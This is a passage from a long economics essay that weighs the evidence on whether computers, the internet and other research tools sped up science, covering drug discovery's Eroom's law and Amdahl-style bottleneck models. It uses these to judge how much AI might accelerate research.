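The prizes also go to older and older work. According to Clancy's review, nearly 90% of awards before the 1970s went to discoveries published in the previous 20 years, and the figure is now closer to 50%. Perhaps recent discoveries are weaker, so committees reach further back. But the delay could also grow because there are more good discoveries than prizes. If physicists make two prizeworthy discoveries a year and the committee can honour only one, the backlog grows and winners wait longer. The survey is somewhat at odds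 with this second explanation, because a committee with more good candidates could be choosier, and recent winners should then look better than earlier ones, which the survey did not find.

Citations have also shifted towards older papers since the 1960s. Recent work may be less useful than it was, or online archives may have made old papers easier to find. The information scientist Staša Milojević measured the variety of research topics without using citations, by counting distinct phrases in equal-sized samples of paper titles. Variety increased for most of the 20th century but fell from 2005 to 2020, the longest such decline since 1900. The decline is in variety per thousand titles, so the total number of topics could still have grown as scientists published many more papers.

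### Which of these findings the argument about AI needs

Progress per unit of effort can fall without total progress falling. *Where I have landed on “ideas getting harder to find”* argues that the pace of growth depends on the balance between rising difficulty and growing effort. If each researcher achieves half as much but there are twice as many researchers, progress continues at the same speed.

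The evidence that research output per unit of effort has fallen is good for drug approvals and for the US economy, where it holds whether one measures growth in percentages or in absolute amounts. The evidence is weaker for science, where each measure has a serious flaw, although most show a fall. For chips, output per unit of effort has fallen only if one measures progress in percentages. For patents, Fort and colleagues find a rise.

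There is less evidence that total progress has slowed. US productivity growth has fallen in percentage terms, but the amount added each year has not shrunk, and the number of highly disruptive papers has held steady.

The finding that no upward break followed computers or the internet has the firmest support, because it doesn't depend on how research effort is measured. Using a method that can detect such a break, Philippon finds one in US productivity around 1930 and connects it with the large-scale use of electricity. Jones and colleagues estimate that the yearly addition to productivity more than tripled between the 1920s and 1950 and has fluctuated around the new level since.

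Philippon's figures put the average US addition at 0.023 a year from 1947 to 1990 and 0.027 from 1991 to 2019, a rise of about a sixth. The average rose from 0.022 to 0.028 in Sweden but fell by more than half in the euro area and Japan, which also had the internet. The US rise is also close to the noise in the data. For the 40 years to 2020, Philippon estimates the average addition at 0.027 with a standard deviation of 0.0036, or 13%. A lasting gain of 10% or 20% could therefore easily go unnoticed, although a doubling would be unmistakable.

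The argument that AI will repeat the pattern of earlier tools depends much more on the lack of a visible speedup after computers and the internet arrived than on a fall in research productivity. If productivity had stayed level since 1950, a sceptic could still say that enormous improvements in tools had failed to raise it. Showing that total progress has been steady would not help an optimist either, because people who expect AI to transform research predict that progress will become several times faster. The rise in research effort matters mainly because it rules out one easy explanation, that computers sped up research but a fall in the number of researchers hid the gain.

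Whether research productivity has fallen affects how long any gain from AI would last. If β is about 4, the growing difficulty of finding ideas soon offsets a one-time gain. If Fort and colleagues are right that ideas have not become harder to find, β is much lower, and a tool that helped researchers find more ideas could raise growth for longer, provided the ideas still spread between firms.

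## What computers and the internet did for researchers

Economists have estimated how much computers and the internet helped researchers by comparing those who got a tool early with similar researchers who got it late. Most of these studies concern email, online journals and other ways of sharing information. They find gains for some researchers, but mostly modest ones.

### What a slow rollout can reveal

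In May 1981 the City University of New York and Yale linked their computers in a network called BITNET. It carried email, files and mailing lists, including one for organic chemists looking for collaborators, but had no web pages. *ICT, Collaboration, and Innovation* (Wernsdorf, Nagler and Watzinger, 2022) counts three US universities on the network in 1981, 133 in 1985 and 365 in 1990. The internet later replaced BITNET, which closed in 1996.

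Suppose one university joined BITNET in 1983 and another in 1987. Between 1982 and 1986, papers rose from 100 to 120 a year at the first and from 100 to 110 at the second. The second grew by 10% before it joined, perhaps because budgets rose or personal computers arrived. If the same forces acted on both, BITNET accounts for only the remaining difference at the first university, 120 papers rather than 110, or about 9% instead of the full 20%. Economists call this a difference-in-differences estimate, and because hundreds of universities joined in different years, they can make the comparison many times.

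The method fails if universities joined because they were already improving. Wernsdorf and colleagues give some reasons to doubt that they did. The heads of computing centres, not the scientists, decided whether to join, and the main cost was leasing a telephone line to the nearest member. Early and late joiners had also followed similar patenting trends before the early ones joined.

### Engineers found new partners

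*Restructuring Research* (Agrawal and Goldfarb, 2006 working paper; journal article 2008) studied 270 US universities that published in seven electrical engineering journals between 1981 and 1991. For every pair of universities, it recorded whether their researchers had written a paper together each year. Collaboration rose by about 40% once both universities had joined BITNET, but did not rise when only one had. This is good evidence that the network mattered, since an ambitious university would presumably have looked for partners whether or not those partners had email.

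The increase was from a very low level, about a 1 in 750 chance that a typical pair would collaborate in a given year. The increase was much larger, at 133%, between the 90 universities with the most federal science funding and the 90 in the middle. Pairs in the same area, such as the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and Northeastern, gained most. Agrawal and Goldfarb suggest that leading universities could now send data to cheaper partners for analysis, and that email works best between people who also meet.

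Middle-ranked universities published more in these journals after they joined. But the journals did not print more papers over the decade, so a gain for one university meant less space for others. Agrawal and Goldfarb say they cannot tell whether engineers as a whole became more productive.

### Life scientists outside the top universities published more

Measuring productivity requires counting everything a scientist publishes. In *The Impact of Information Technology on Scientists' Productivity, Quality and Collaboration Patterns*, Ding, Levin and colleagues (2009) did this for 3,771 life scientists at 430 US institutions. They followed each scientist from the doctorate until 1993 at the latest and recorded when the scientist's employer joined BITNET.

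On average, scientists did not publish significantly more once they had the network, but some groups did. Output rose by 17% at universities ranked 26th to 50th and by 6% at those ranked lower, but not at the top 25. Women published 13% more and found more new co-authors than men did. Ding and colleagues think email helped women more because they were less free to travel or move. Scientists 9 to 14 years past their doctorate published about 16% more, while those near the end of their careers gained nothing.

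Scientists at the top 25 universities did not write more papers, but they published in journals that were cited 11% more on average. There was no such improvement at lower-ranked universities. Email may therefore have helped leading scientists do better work and helped others do more work, although a journal's standing is only a rough measure of a paper's quality.

The average effect is uncertain. *The Impact of Information Technology on Academic Scientists' Productivity and Collaboration Patterns*, the version published in a journal in 2010, used a smaller sample of 3,114 scientists at 314 institutions and did find that BITNET raised output on average. An effect that depends on which scientists are in the sample can't be very large.

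### More patents, but less cited ones

Wernsdorf and colleagues found that BITNET also increased university patents, adding 0.3 a year for every 100,000 people living near a university. That was about a third of the number these areas later produced. But many universities had hardly patented at all, and the increase is only 11% in a statistical model better suited to such small numbers. Nearly all of the increase came from universities outside big cities.

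The extra patents came mostly from new teams, and all of them drew on scientific papers, directly or through other patents. Companies near the universities had no access to BITNET and did not change how much they patented, so a local boom is unlikely to explain the increase. But later patents cited the average university patent about 13% less than before. The new patents were also longer and more like existing ones, so counting patents overstates what the network achieved.

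Companies do most of the research in rich countries, so their use of networks matters more for the national figures. Wernsdorf and colleagues cite a study by Forman and van Zeebroeck, who found that basic internet access did not make company inventors more productive.

### Did online journals narrow science?

Once journals went online in the 1990s, researchers could read far more of the literature. *Electronic Publication and the Narrowing of Science and Scholarship* (Evans, 2008) used a database of 34 million articles and found that as more journal issues came online, researchers cited newer papers and fewer different ones. Evans's explanation was that people browsing printed volumes come across unexpected papers, while people following links soon arrive at what everyone else is reading. Searching became more efficient, but scientists might settle on a shared view too early.

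Other researchers replied that citations overall were moving in the opposite direction. *The decline in the concentration of citations, 1900-2007* (2008) found that citations had become less concentrated on a few papers, and that the share of papers nobody cites had fallen. *On the Shoulders of Giants* (2014) found that a growing share of citations went to older papers between 1990 and 2013. *Rise of the Rest* (2014) found that the share of citations going to journals outside the ten most cited in their field rose from 27% in 1995 to 47% in 2013, though part of that rise could be due to there being more journals.

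These trends don't quite refute Evans, because going online could have narrowed citation while something else broadened it by more. For the same reason, they don't show that the internet broadened citation. *A Century of Science* (2017) reports that the average age of the papers scientists cite doubled between 1900 and 2015, and most of those years came before the web.

Google Scholar ranks results partly by how often others have cited them, which favours older papers. *Back to the past* (2016) asks whether this has changed what researchers read and cite, and Narayanan and Kapoor worry that the search engine steers attention to famous papers. Both effects are plausible but hard to test, because everyone got Google Scholar at once in 2004, leaving no late adopters to compare with.

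### Most of the citation boost was an illusion

Journals went online at different times, which allowed a better test. *Does Online Availability Increase Citations?* (McCabe and Snyder, 2015) recorded when each volume of 100 economics and business journals went online, and through which website. Earlier studies had reported very large effects. One found that computer science papers available online received 336% more citations than those only in print. But if organisers put the best papers online, those papers would have been cited more anyway.

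McCabe and Snyder could reproduce such results, and then make them disappear by accounting for more of the differences between volumes:

| What the comparison accounts for | Typical increase in citations from going online |
|---|---|
| General trends over time | nearly 300% |
| Also how often each volume is usually cited | 5% |
| Also how citations rise and fall as a volume ages | 1% |

The last step matters because citations to a paper normally rise for some years and then decline. If a volume goes online while its citations are still rising, the website appears to have caused the rise. McCabe and Snyder think this problem also affects Evans's results. Using similar methods, they reproduced a finding from a later paper by Evans and a co-author, but it disappeared once they adjusted for age and trends.

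JSTOR, an online archive that holds complete runs of many journals, raised citations by about 10%, and the effect was generally largest for the oldest papers. It helped obscure papers about as much as famous ones and raised the share of papers that anyone cited at all, so easier access did not narrow what people used in this field. The gains were largest outside the rich Western countries, whose libraries probably had more printed journals, but lower-ranked US universities gained no more than leading ones.

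An experiment by Davis and colleagues, which McCabe and Snyder describe, also found no effect of free access on citations. Journals of the American Physiological Society made randomly chosen papers free to read at once and kept the rest behind a paywall for a year. After that year, the free papers had no more citations than the others. Most people who write physiology papers probably already had access through a library.

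Citations show only that other authors used a paper, not whether it helped them discover anything. McCabe and Snyder point out that if slightly easier access had quadrupled citations, most citations could not have been worth much.

### A randomised test with Wikipedia

Thompson and Hanley (2017), in *Science Is Shaped by Wikipedia*, ran an experiment that could detect Wikipedia's influence even on papers that did not cite it. They paid doctoral students $100 each for articles on graduate-level chemistry topics that Wikipedia did not yet cover. The students wrote 43 articles, and Thompson and Hanley uploaded a random half in January 2015 and withheld the rest. They then compared the wording of all the articles with that of new papers in 50 chemistry journals.

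Over the following months, the wording of journal papers became less similar to that of the unpublished articles, as the field moved on to other topics, but slightly more similar to that of the published ones. Uploading an article raised the number of papers most similar to it by about 7%. Thompson and Hanley estimate that each article influenced about 250 papers to some extent, assuming the effect in one publisher's journals holds for all of chemistry.

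Wikipedia's influence was strongest in the introductions of papers and weakest in the methods sections. Chemists may have used Wikipedia more to describe how their work fitted into the field than to decide what to do in the laboratory. However, the study covered only three to nine months after each upload, so most of the experiments in those papers must have been under way before the articles appeared. Thompson and Hanley found no sign that papers more similar to the uploaded articles later received more or fewer citations.

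Wikipedia influenced scientists in the richest countries most and had no measurable influence on those in the poorest. Thompson and Hanley suggest that this may be because people in poorer countries use Wikipedia less, or because an article is most useful to someone who can also read the papers it cites. A second experiment used 45 articles on econometrics, but they had too few readers for the experiment to detect an effect.

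### Software is harder to study

Nobody seems to have produced comparable evidence on statistical packages such as SPSS, or on computing power. A university joins a network on a known date, but researchers take up software one at a time, and the most ambitious may well do so first. Agrawal and Goldfarb mention that personal computers and TeX, a program for typesetting mathematics, also made collaboration easier in the 1980s. They credit BITNET with the change they found only because the timing of the change matches the date each university joined.

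The studies show what happened when researchers could reach each other and the literature more easily, but they provide little evidence about what researchers gained from better calculation, such as a chemist being able to simulate a molecule. This is a large gap because computers improved calculation more than anything else.

### Why national figures show so little

Networks helped some researchers, often those outside the leading universities, publish 6–17% more, often by working with new partners. This supports the view that tools helped while something else held productivity down, but it doesn't show how much research as a whole improved. The estimates are too high if early users took journal space or discoveries from others, and too low if late users also benefited from the early users' ideas.

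No gain is visible in the national figures, a puzzle much like the one Solow posed about computers in the wider economy. The gains may have been small, or they may have gone into more papers and patents that each contributed less, as the fall in citations per patent suggests. The growing difficulty of research may have cancelled them out, or the national figures may be too noisy to show them.

A rough calculation suggests that small gains and noisy figures are enough. Suppose the top 25 universities write 40% of papers in the life sciences, the next 25 write 20% and the others write 40%. These shares are guesses. With the estimates from Ding and colleagues, BITNET then raised output by about 6% overall:

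0.4 × 0% + 0.2 × 17% + 0.4 × 6% = 5.8%

If every researcher in the country, including those in companies, gained 6% at once, and technology advanced 6% faster as a result, total factor productivity growth of 1.2% a year would rise to 1.27%. Both assumptions are very generous.

To see whether anyone would notice, one needs to know how much growth varies anyway. Philippon's estimate of the average yearly addition to US productivity over 40 years, 0.027, has a margin of error of 0.0036. If each year's swing is independent of the last, single years must vary by about 0.0036 × √40, or 0.023, which is 84% of the average. An economist who compares the n years before a tool arrived with the n years after it should therefore expect the two averages to differ by about 84% × √(2/n) through chance alone. For a gain g to stand out, it should be at least twice that, which requires

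n = 5.6 / g²

| Lasting gain in research output | Years of data needed before and after |
|---|---|
| 6% | 1,600 |
| 10% | 560 |
| 17% | 190 |
| 40% | 35 |
| 100% | 6 |

Even if every researcher had gained as much as those at the middle-ranked universities, it would take almost two centuries of data both before and after the gain to be confident that it happened. If research keeps getting harder at the rate Bloom and colleagues measured, with productivity halving every 13 years, the added difficulty would cancel a 6% gain in about 13 months.

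BITNET was only one of many tools. If ten tools had each raised output by 6%, and the gains multiplied, researchers would have ended up about 79% more productive. If the tools had all arrived at once, a jump of that size would show up within a decade or so. But if they arrived one after another over 70 years, they would have added only about 0.8% a year to productivity. In the growth equation used earlier, with β at 4, that raises steady growth by about a fifth of a percentage point, without a sudden break.

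## Fields where one step became thousands of times cheaper

A gain of 6% or 17% is easy to miss in noisy data. But in a few fields, one step of research became thousands or even millions of times cheaper. If that step had been what limited progress, the speedup would have been obvious. These fields are the hardest to explain for anyone who expects better tools to bring faster progress. Drug discovery is the best-known example.

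### Fewer drugs per dollar

*Diagnosing the decline in pharmaceutical R&D efficiency* (Scannell et al., 2012) found that the number of new drugs approved in the United States per inflation-adjusted dollar of industry research spending had halved about every nine years since 1950, a roughly hundredfold fall over 60 years. The paper named this pattern Eroom's law, which is "Moore" spelled backwards.

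Bloom and colleagues found a somewhat smaller decline, 11-fold between 1970 and 2007, compared with the 17-fold decline Eroom's law implies. The gap is partly due to their adjusting spending for wages, which rise faster than prices.

Over the same decades, the industry's tools improved enormously. Scannell and Bosley (2016), in *When Quality Beats Quantity*, quote these figures from the 2012 paper:

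| Step | Improvement | Period |
|---|---|---|
| Making drug-like molecules | about 800 times as many per chemist per year | 1980s and 1990s |
| Sequencing DNA | over a billion times faster | since the 1970s |
| Working out a protein's structure with X-rays | at least 1,000 times fewer hours of work | about 50 years |
| Testing a library of compounds against a protein | a tenth of the cost | since the mid-1990s |

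A human genome cost about $100 million to sequence in 2001 and about $500 in 2022. When people predict that AI will transform medicine, Scannell likes to joke that drugs cost 100 times more to discover than in 1950 because "our computers have slowed down." The Century of Biology's *AI Versus Eroom's Law*, an essay by a biotech investor, quotes the joke before arguing for more optimism.

### What Scannell and colleagues blamed

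One of the four main causes proposed in the 2012 paper was the "better than the Beatles" problem. Songwriters would struggle if every new song had to beat the Beatles and the Beatles' records were free. Drug companies are in a similar position because old drugs still work after their patents expire, when they cost about a tenth as much. *Eroom's Law and the decline in the productivity of biopharmaceutical R&D*, a later essay by Scannell, reports that these cheap copies, called generics, made up a third of US prescriptions in 1994 and over 90% now. Companies have little reason to look for another blood-pressure pill, so they work on diseases where research has usually failed.

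Regulators also asked for more evidence each time a drug harmed people, and they rarely dropped a requirement later. Doctors in the 1950s could try new compounds on patients in ways that would now horrify people. Trials have also become much more expensive. According to The Century of Biology, a founder of the drug company Regeneron recalls paying $10,000 per patient when the company started in 1988, and says the figure can now reach $500,000.

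The other two causes concern how companies behaved. For decades they could afford to add staff and projects without asking whether each addition helped. They also put too much faith in basic biology and in rapidly testing huge numbers of compounds against a single protein.

Generics and regulation would have made new drugs more expensive even if laboratories had kept their old methods, so they fit the view that tools offset rising difficulty. If the explanation is misplaced faith in brute force, however, the tools did little for the industry or drew it away from methods that worked better.

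### Why a better test beats a bigger search

Scannell and Bosley tried to explain why such large improvements achieved so little. Suppose a company tests compounds on sick mice and gives the most promising ones to patients. They call the correlation between how the compounds rank in mice and how they would rank in patients the test's predictive validity. It is 1 if the two rankings match exactly and 0 if they are unrelated.

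In one of their examples, a tenth of the compounds would work in patients, and a compound passes a test if its score is in the top tenth. A company can use one very good test, or it can use several weaker ones in a row and keep only the compounds that pass them all. The last column shows the results for a company with 1,000 compounds, 100 of which would work.

| Tests in a row | Correlation | Compounds screened per working drug found | Working drugs found among 1,000 |
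|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9 | 14 | 71 |
| 2 | 0.7 | 33 | 30 |
| 3 | 0.6 | 70 | 14 |

The single good test finds five times as many working drugs as the three weaker ones. It also passes a larger share of compounds that work, so the company wastes less money on failed trials.

A simplified version of their model shows how a better test compares with a bigger search. Assume that test scores and effects in patients both follow a bell curve, and that the company picks the compound with the highest score. On average, that compound's effect in patients, measured in standard deviations above the average compound, is:

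effect = correlation × expected top score

The expected top score is 3.85 standard deviations above the mean among 10,000 compounds, 4.39 among 100,000 and 4.86 among a million. The top score rises slowly because extreme values are rare.

| Compounds tested | Effect if correlation is 0.4 | Effect if correlation is 0.5 | Effect if correlation is 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 1.54 | 1.93 | 2.31 |
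| 100,000 | 1.76 | 2.20 | 2.64 |
| 1,000,000 | 1.95 | 2.43 | 2.92 |

Raising the correlation from 0.4 to 0.5 helps about as much as testing 100 times as many compounds, so a company that tests 100 times as many while its correlation falls from 0.5 to 0.4 ends up about where it started. In the full model, a change of 0.1 usually outweighs a tenfold change in the number of compounds. Scannell and Bosley suggest that most people in the industry would think a change of 0.1 too small to matter or to detect.

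Scannell and Bosley suspect that the average correlation between test results and results in patients has fallen, because good tests lead to good drugs and are then no longer needed. An antibiotic that cures an infected mouse will often cure an infected person, so companies quickly found good antibiotics, which then became generics and left little profit in finding more. Nobody has a good test for the diseases that remain, such as Alzheimer's and advanced cancers. This is a more precise version of the low-hanging fruit explanation. Scannell and Bosley criticise the usual version as circular, since people infer that discoveries have become harder from the fact that they have slowed.

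Their version is also hard to check, because measuring a test's correlation precisely would require researchers to give patients many compounds, most of them useless. The model shows that a small fall in correlation would be enough to explain Eroom's law, but not that such a fall happened.

Companies also have little incentive to develop better tests. A patent protects a new molecule, but once a trial shows that a new way of attacking a disease works, competitors can use that knowledge without having paid for the test that led to it. Scannell notes that about 1,500 cancer compounds were in human trials in 2018, based on laboratory tests that nearly everyone involved considered inadequate. AI may not change where the money goes. The health-data company IQVIA (2026) reports that most of the AI research deals drug companies signed in 2025 were for discovery, mainly of small molecules.

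### Whether cheap chemistry or sequencing removed the limit

The number of compounds tested probably never limited drug discovery. In the industry's most productive decades, from about 1940 to 1970, researchers tested few compounds, but often directly on patients, and the results predicted very well what would work in other patients.

Work before human trials also makes up only an estimated 7% of what companies spend on developing a drug, according to a 2024 report for the US health department cited in The Century of Biology. If that work became free, developing a drug would cost about 7% less. However, early research also determines which compounds go into trials. If two compounds in ten succeeded instead of one, a company would pay for five sets of trials per approved drug instead of ten. The Century of Biology bases its case for AI on this kind of gain.

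It is unclear whether drug companies would have found more or fewer drugs without mass screening, because nobody has separated two possible effects. If they would have run out of well-understood diseases anyway, they would have found even fewer drugs without it. In the table above, a company with a correlation of 0.4 and only 10,000 compounds does worse than one with a million. But if companies adopted mass screening in place of slower tests that predicted better, they might have found more drugs without it.

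The case for cheap sequencing is clearer, because many of the drugs for rare diseases would probably not exist without it. When researchers know which gene causes a disease, they can build a laboratory test around that gene and pick patients with the faulty version. Drugs whose mechanism has genetic support are two to three times as likely to succeed, according to The Century of Biology. Scannell thinks this explains most of the recent improvement, which has come largely in rare diseases and certain cancers. Common diseases have benefited much less, because they seldom depend on a single gene.

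### Drug discovery since 2010

Eroom's law stopped holding around 2010. Until then, the United States approved 20 to 30 new drugs in a typical year. It now approves roughly twice as many, though the average new drug is for fewer patients. In Decoding Bio's *A Conversation with Jack Scannell*, Scannell says that drugs per billion dollars have "bumped around flat" since then. That would be an improvement, because another 15 years of halving every nine years would have cut the figure to less than a third of its 2010 level, but the figure has not begun to recover from its earlier hundredfold fall.

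Other measures are less encouraging. *The pharmaceutical productivity gap* (2024) examined the 200 largest drug companies and more than 80,000 trials from 2012 to 2023, and put the cost of a new drug above $3.5 billion. It found that efficiency had stabilised, but too many drugs still failed in late trials for a lasting turnaround. Deloitte's *Sixteen Years of Watching the Needle Move* reports that the biggest companies' average cost per drug rose from $1.19 billion in 2010 to $2.67 billion in 2025. Their expected return on research fell from 10.1% to 1.2% in 2022, then recovered to 7.0% in 2025. Without GLP-1s, the new obesity and diabetes drugs, the 2025 figure would have been 2.9%. Returns also depend on drug prices, so they are a rough guide to how well research is going.

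The number of drugs in development worldwide also roughly quadrupled, from 5,995 in 2001 to 23,875 in 2025, according to Fierce Biotech's *Biopharma R&D pipeline shrinks for 1st time in 30 years* (2026). It then slipped to 22,940 at the start of 2026, partly because of a change in how the data are collected. Meanwhile, yearly approvals in the United States only about doubled.

### A lifetime of arithmetic in a minute

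Regression, one of economists' main tasks, sped up even more. It estimates how one quantity, such as wages, varies with others, such as schooling and age. Benjamin Jones writes that the central calculation for one regression on a large data set would take him a lifetime by hand and takes his computer a minute. If a lifetime means 40 years of 2,000 working hours, the computer is nearly 5 million times faster. Economic understanding has not sped up nearly as much, and Jones concludes that other steps hold it back.

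Jones offers no measure of progress in economics, but the conclusion is hard to dispute, because even a thousandfold speed-up would be obvious. But the factor of 5 million overstates what economists gained. Nobody spent a lifetime on one regression, presumably because no single result was worth that much. Without computers, economists ran small regressions or worked on theory instead. The computer's benefit was the value of the extra studies it allowed, which is far less than what they would have cost to do by hand.

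Calculation did limit research that needs a great deal of data. Without computers, much of the evidence about research productivity would not exist. Fort and colleagues could not have linked patents to the records of private employers across the United States, and Evans could not have traced citations through 34 million articles. Economics would have been more theoretical, with fewer facts to test its theories against.

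Once calculation became nearly instant, other steps took up most of the time. Jones lists the steps in a study that uses confidential US government records. An economist has to find a question and a way to answer it, get approval from the Census Bureau, gain access to a secure data centre and learn how the records are organised. The economist then writes and runs the code, goes through many rounds of checking and waits for an official review of what can be published. A faster computer does little to speed up any of these steps except running the code.

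### Where calculation did hold science back

Particle physics is a weaker example for the sceptics. Physicists needed computers to get as far as they did, even though, as Hall pointed out, people still did a large share of the work.

In the 1950s and 1960s, many detectors photographed particle tracks, and laboratories hired people to examine the photographs by eye. The Large Hadron Collider near Geneva produces up to a billion collisions a second, and only about one in a billion yields a Higgs boson, the particle that physicists built it to find. If a person took one minute to check each collision, finding one Higgs boson would take more than 8,000 years of full-time work. Without computers, particle physicists could have studied only events common enough for people to spot.

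Faster computers did not bring forward the discovery of the Higgs boson in proportion to their gains in speed. Theorists predicted the particle in 1964. European governments approved the Large Hadron Collider in 1994, it began operating in 2008, and physicists announced the discovery in 2012. For much of that time, physicists were waiting for a machine powerful enough to produce the particle.

Calculation was also a serious obstacle for the first researchers to study protein shapes. X-rays passing through a protein crystal leave a pattern of spots, and turning that pattern into a three-dimensional structure takes an enormous amount of arithmetic. John Kendrew used EDSAC, an early computer at Cambridge, to solve the structure of myoglobin in 1958, the first for any protein, and shared a Nobel Prize in 1962. *Computers and Science* (2026), a set of slides on the first university computers,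 cites this as an example of what those computers made possible. As computers improved, growing a usable crystal became a larger part of the work, until AI systems such as AlphaFold could predict many structures without one.

The slides also suggest a way to measure what early computers did for science. Computers were expensive (a UNIVAC I cost $1.5 million in 1951), so universities bought them at different times. The first had one in 1951, and by 1969 every research-intensive university had access to one. Economists can therefore compare early and late adopters, much as they did with BITNET.

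### Computers that helped design computers

Chip design is the closest past case of a tool that improves itself. Engineers laid out the first microprocessors by hand. Later they wrote programs to check the drawings and simulate circuits before building them. Eventually they could describe in writing what a chip should do and let software place and connect most of the transistors. The software ran on computers made from earlier chips, so each generation of chips helped engineers design the next.

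Bloom and colleagues estimate that density grew at a steady pace while research effort rose 18-fold, even though a loop like this might have accelerated progress or at least let companies manage with fewer engineers.

Without design software, however, complex processors would probably have stopped improving within a decade or two. Drawing a layout by hand was manageable when a chip had a few thousand transistors, but it would soon have become the limiting step. After 25 doublings, chips have about 34 million times as many transistors, so if the drawings for an early chip took one person a year, the same method would now take about 34 million person-years. Memory chips might have kept improving for longer, because they repeat one simple pattern.

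The software couldn't do much of the work. The number of transistors on a chip depends mainly on how small a factory can make them. Engineers can simulate parts of the manufacturing process, but they still have to run test wafers through the machines, which takes weeks, and find out what went wrong. Smaller transistors also required new machines and materials, which companies hired more people to develop.

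The figures also give a rough idea of how close chip progress came to sustaining itself. Research productivity fell by about 0.2% for each 1% improvement in density, even with whatever help engineers got from better computers. If better design tools had raised productivity by a further 0.2% for each 1% improvement, the decline would have stopped, and a fixed number of researchers could have kept Moore's law going. A larger boost would have made progress accelerate.

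For the whole economy, the equivalent shortfall is more than 3%. The shortfall for chips may be so much smaller because chips improve the tools for making chips, or because transistors had unusual physical room to shrink. Because the net effect was still negative, Jones expects a sudden improvement in AI to speed up progress in chips more at first than in the long run.

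## How far slow steps limit the speed of the whole

When one step of research became thousands of times cheaper, the other steps usually went on setting the pace. Amdahl's law, which the computer designer Gene Amdahl put forward in 1967 for computer programs, gives the size of the gain:

speed-up = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

Here p is the share of the total time that the improved step used to take, and s is how many times faster that step becomes. The other steps still take 1 − p of the original total, and the improved step now takes p/s of it.

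In the biomedical project where AI did 5% of the work 100 times faster, the overall speed-up is 1/(0.95 + 0.0005), or 1.052. An infinitely fast tool would raise that only to 1.053. If an infinitely fast tool did a step that takes a third of the time, the speed-up would be 1/(2/3), or 1.5. In general, if tools speed up steps that take a fraction p of a project's time, the overall speed-up can't exceed 1/(1 − p). A project can therefore go ten times faster only if those steps take at least 90% of its time.

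The law assumes that a project has a fixed list of steps, that researchers do them one after another, and that the money and people assigned to each step stay the same. In practice, a laboratory that saves money on one step can spend it on another.

### Research as a list of tasks

In his 2025 model of AI in research, Benjamin Jones lets laboratories move their money. He treats research as a large number of tasks, such as choosing a question, running an experiment and analysing the results. People can do any of them. Machines, which include microscopes and centrifuges as well as computers, can do only some, and a laboratory uses a machine only where it gets more done per dollar than a person would. The pace of progress is a kind of average of how much of each task gets done:

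pace = d × (w₁r₁^θ + w₂r₂^θ + …)^(1/θ)

Each r is the amount of one task that gets done, each w is the weight of that task, and d covers everything else, including how hard the field has become. The lower θ is, the more the weakest tasks drag down the average. To see how, take two equally important tasks that both start at 1, and improve one of them 100-fold:

| θ | Kind of average | Pace after the improvement |
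|---|---|---|
| 1 | ordinary (arithmetic) mean | 50.5 |
| 0 | geometric mean | 10 |
| −1 | harmonic mean | 1.98 |
| minus infinity | the lower of the two | 1 |

If θ is zero or more, improving one task without limit raises the pace without limit. If θ is below zero, the pace has a ceiling. In this example, the ceiling is 2 when θ is −1.

Amdahl's law corresponds to θ = −1. The formula then becomes d / (w₁/r₁ + w₂/r₂ + …), where each w/r is like the time one step takes and the denominator is the sum of these times.

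### Why the gain can exceed Amdahl's limit

About two thirds of research spending in rich countries goes to people. Jones therefore assumes that machines account for the other third, sets θ at −1, and calculates the effect of making machines infinitely good at the tasks they already do. Amdahl's law gives a speedup of 1.5 times, but Jones gets 2.25 times.

Suppose a laboratory spends $3 million a year, $2 million on researchers and $1 million on machines. Each project takes 12 months, 8 for the researchers' steps and 4 for the machines'. With infinitely good machines, the 4 months disappear, and projects go 1.5 times faster. The laboratory also no longer needs to spend anything on machines, so it can hire 50% more researchers with that $1 million. The larger staff finishes the remaining steps 1.5 times faster, in 5⅓ months instead of 8. The total speed-up is 1.5 × 1.5, or 2.25.

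For machines that improve by a factor of s, where p is now the share of spending that goes on them, Jones's result with θ at −1 comes to:

speed-up = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/√s)²

The square root appears because the laboratory spends less on the machines' steps as those steps get cheaper, and so gives up some of the extra speed. A tenfold improvement in the machines makes research 1.7 times faster, and a 100-fold improvement makes it 2.04 times faster. Any further improvement, however large, adds at most another 10%.

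The second factor of 1.5 depends on laboratories being able to hire more researchers. Jones assumes that they can get as many as they want at the going wage, which he considers a reasonable starting point because research is only about 3% of the economy. That seems right for a single laboratory. But if every laboratory in a country tried to hire 50% more researchers, they would mostly bid up wages, since new researchers take decades to raise and train. With a fixed number of researchers, the gain falls back to 1.5. *Past Automation and Future A.I* (Jones and Tonetti, 2026) derives a formula for the whole economy that keeps all other inputs fixed, and it also gives exactly 1.5 with the same θ and a one-third share.

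AI would not improve every machine, either. A laboratory also pays for particle detectors, buildings and electricity. If AI covers only half of the machines' tasks, infinitely good AI speeds up research by a factor of 1.2 × 1.2, or 1.44. A speedup of that size would still matter a great deal if it lasted. Jones notes that raising yearly growth from 1.8% to 2.6%, about the same proportion, would make people 50 times richer after 150 years, rather than about 15 times. He doesn't expect a single burst of better AI to raise growth for that long, because research gets harder as technology advances.

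### What changes when AI takes over people's tasks

The ceiling rises quickly once AI also does work that people do now. If AI takes over a quarter of the researchers' tasks, the tasks left to people, which used to account for half of all spending, now get all of it, so the gain is at most 2 × 2, or 4. If it takes over 90%, the remaining tasks used to account for one fifteenth of spending, and the gain is at most 15 × 15, or 225. The table also shows what happens if a country can't increase its number of researchers, but those whose tasks AI has taken over can move to the remaining ones.

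| Share of people's tasks that AI takes over | Most that research can speed up | With a fixed number of researchers |
|---|---|---|
| none | 2.25-fold | 1.5-fold |
| 25% | 4-fold | 2.7-fold |
| 50% | 9-fold | 6-fold |
| 75% | 36-fold | 24-fold |
| 90% | 225-fold | 150-fold |

These ceilings assume infinitely good machines. A tenfold speed-up needs machines about 100 times better than today's if AI takes over 60% of people's tasks, but about 10 times better if it takes over 80%. Jones concludes that the range of tasks AI can do matters more than how well it does them. Very capable AI could speed up progress enormously in pure mathematics or software design, where nearly all the work is thinking. It would do much less in drug development or particle physics, where experiments are a large part of the work.

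The model also implies that simply replacing researchers with AI may speed up research less than some people expect. Suppose machines now do half the tasks and account for a third of the spending. With θ at −1, they get four times as much done per dollar as people would. If machines took over every remaining task with the same advantage, research would go four times as fast as with people alone. But today's machines already make it 1.8 times as fast, so full automation would add only a factor of 2.25. For a much larger gain, AI researchers would have to be far cheaper or far better than human ones, as some forecasts assume they will be.

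### Measuring the strength of bottlenecks

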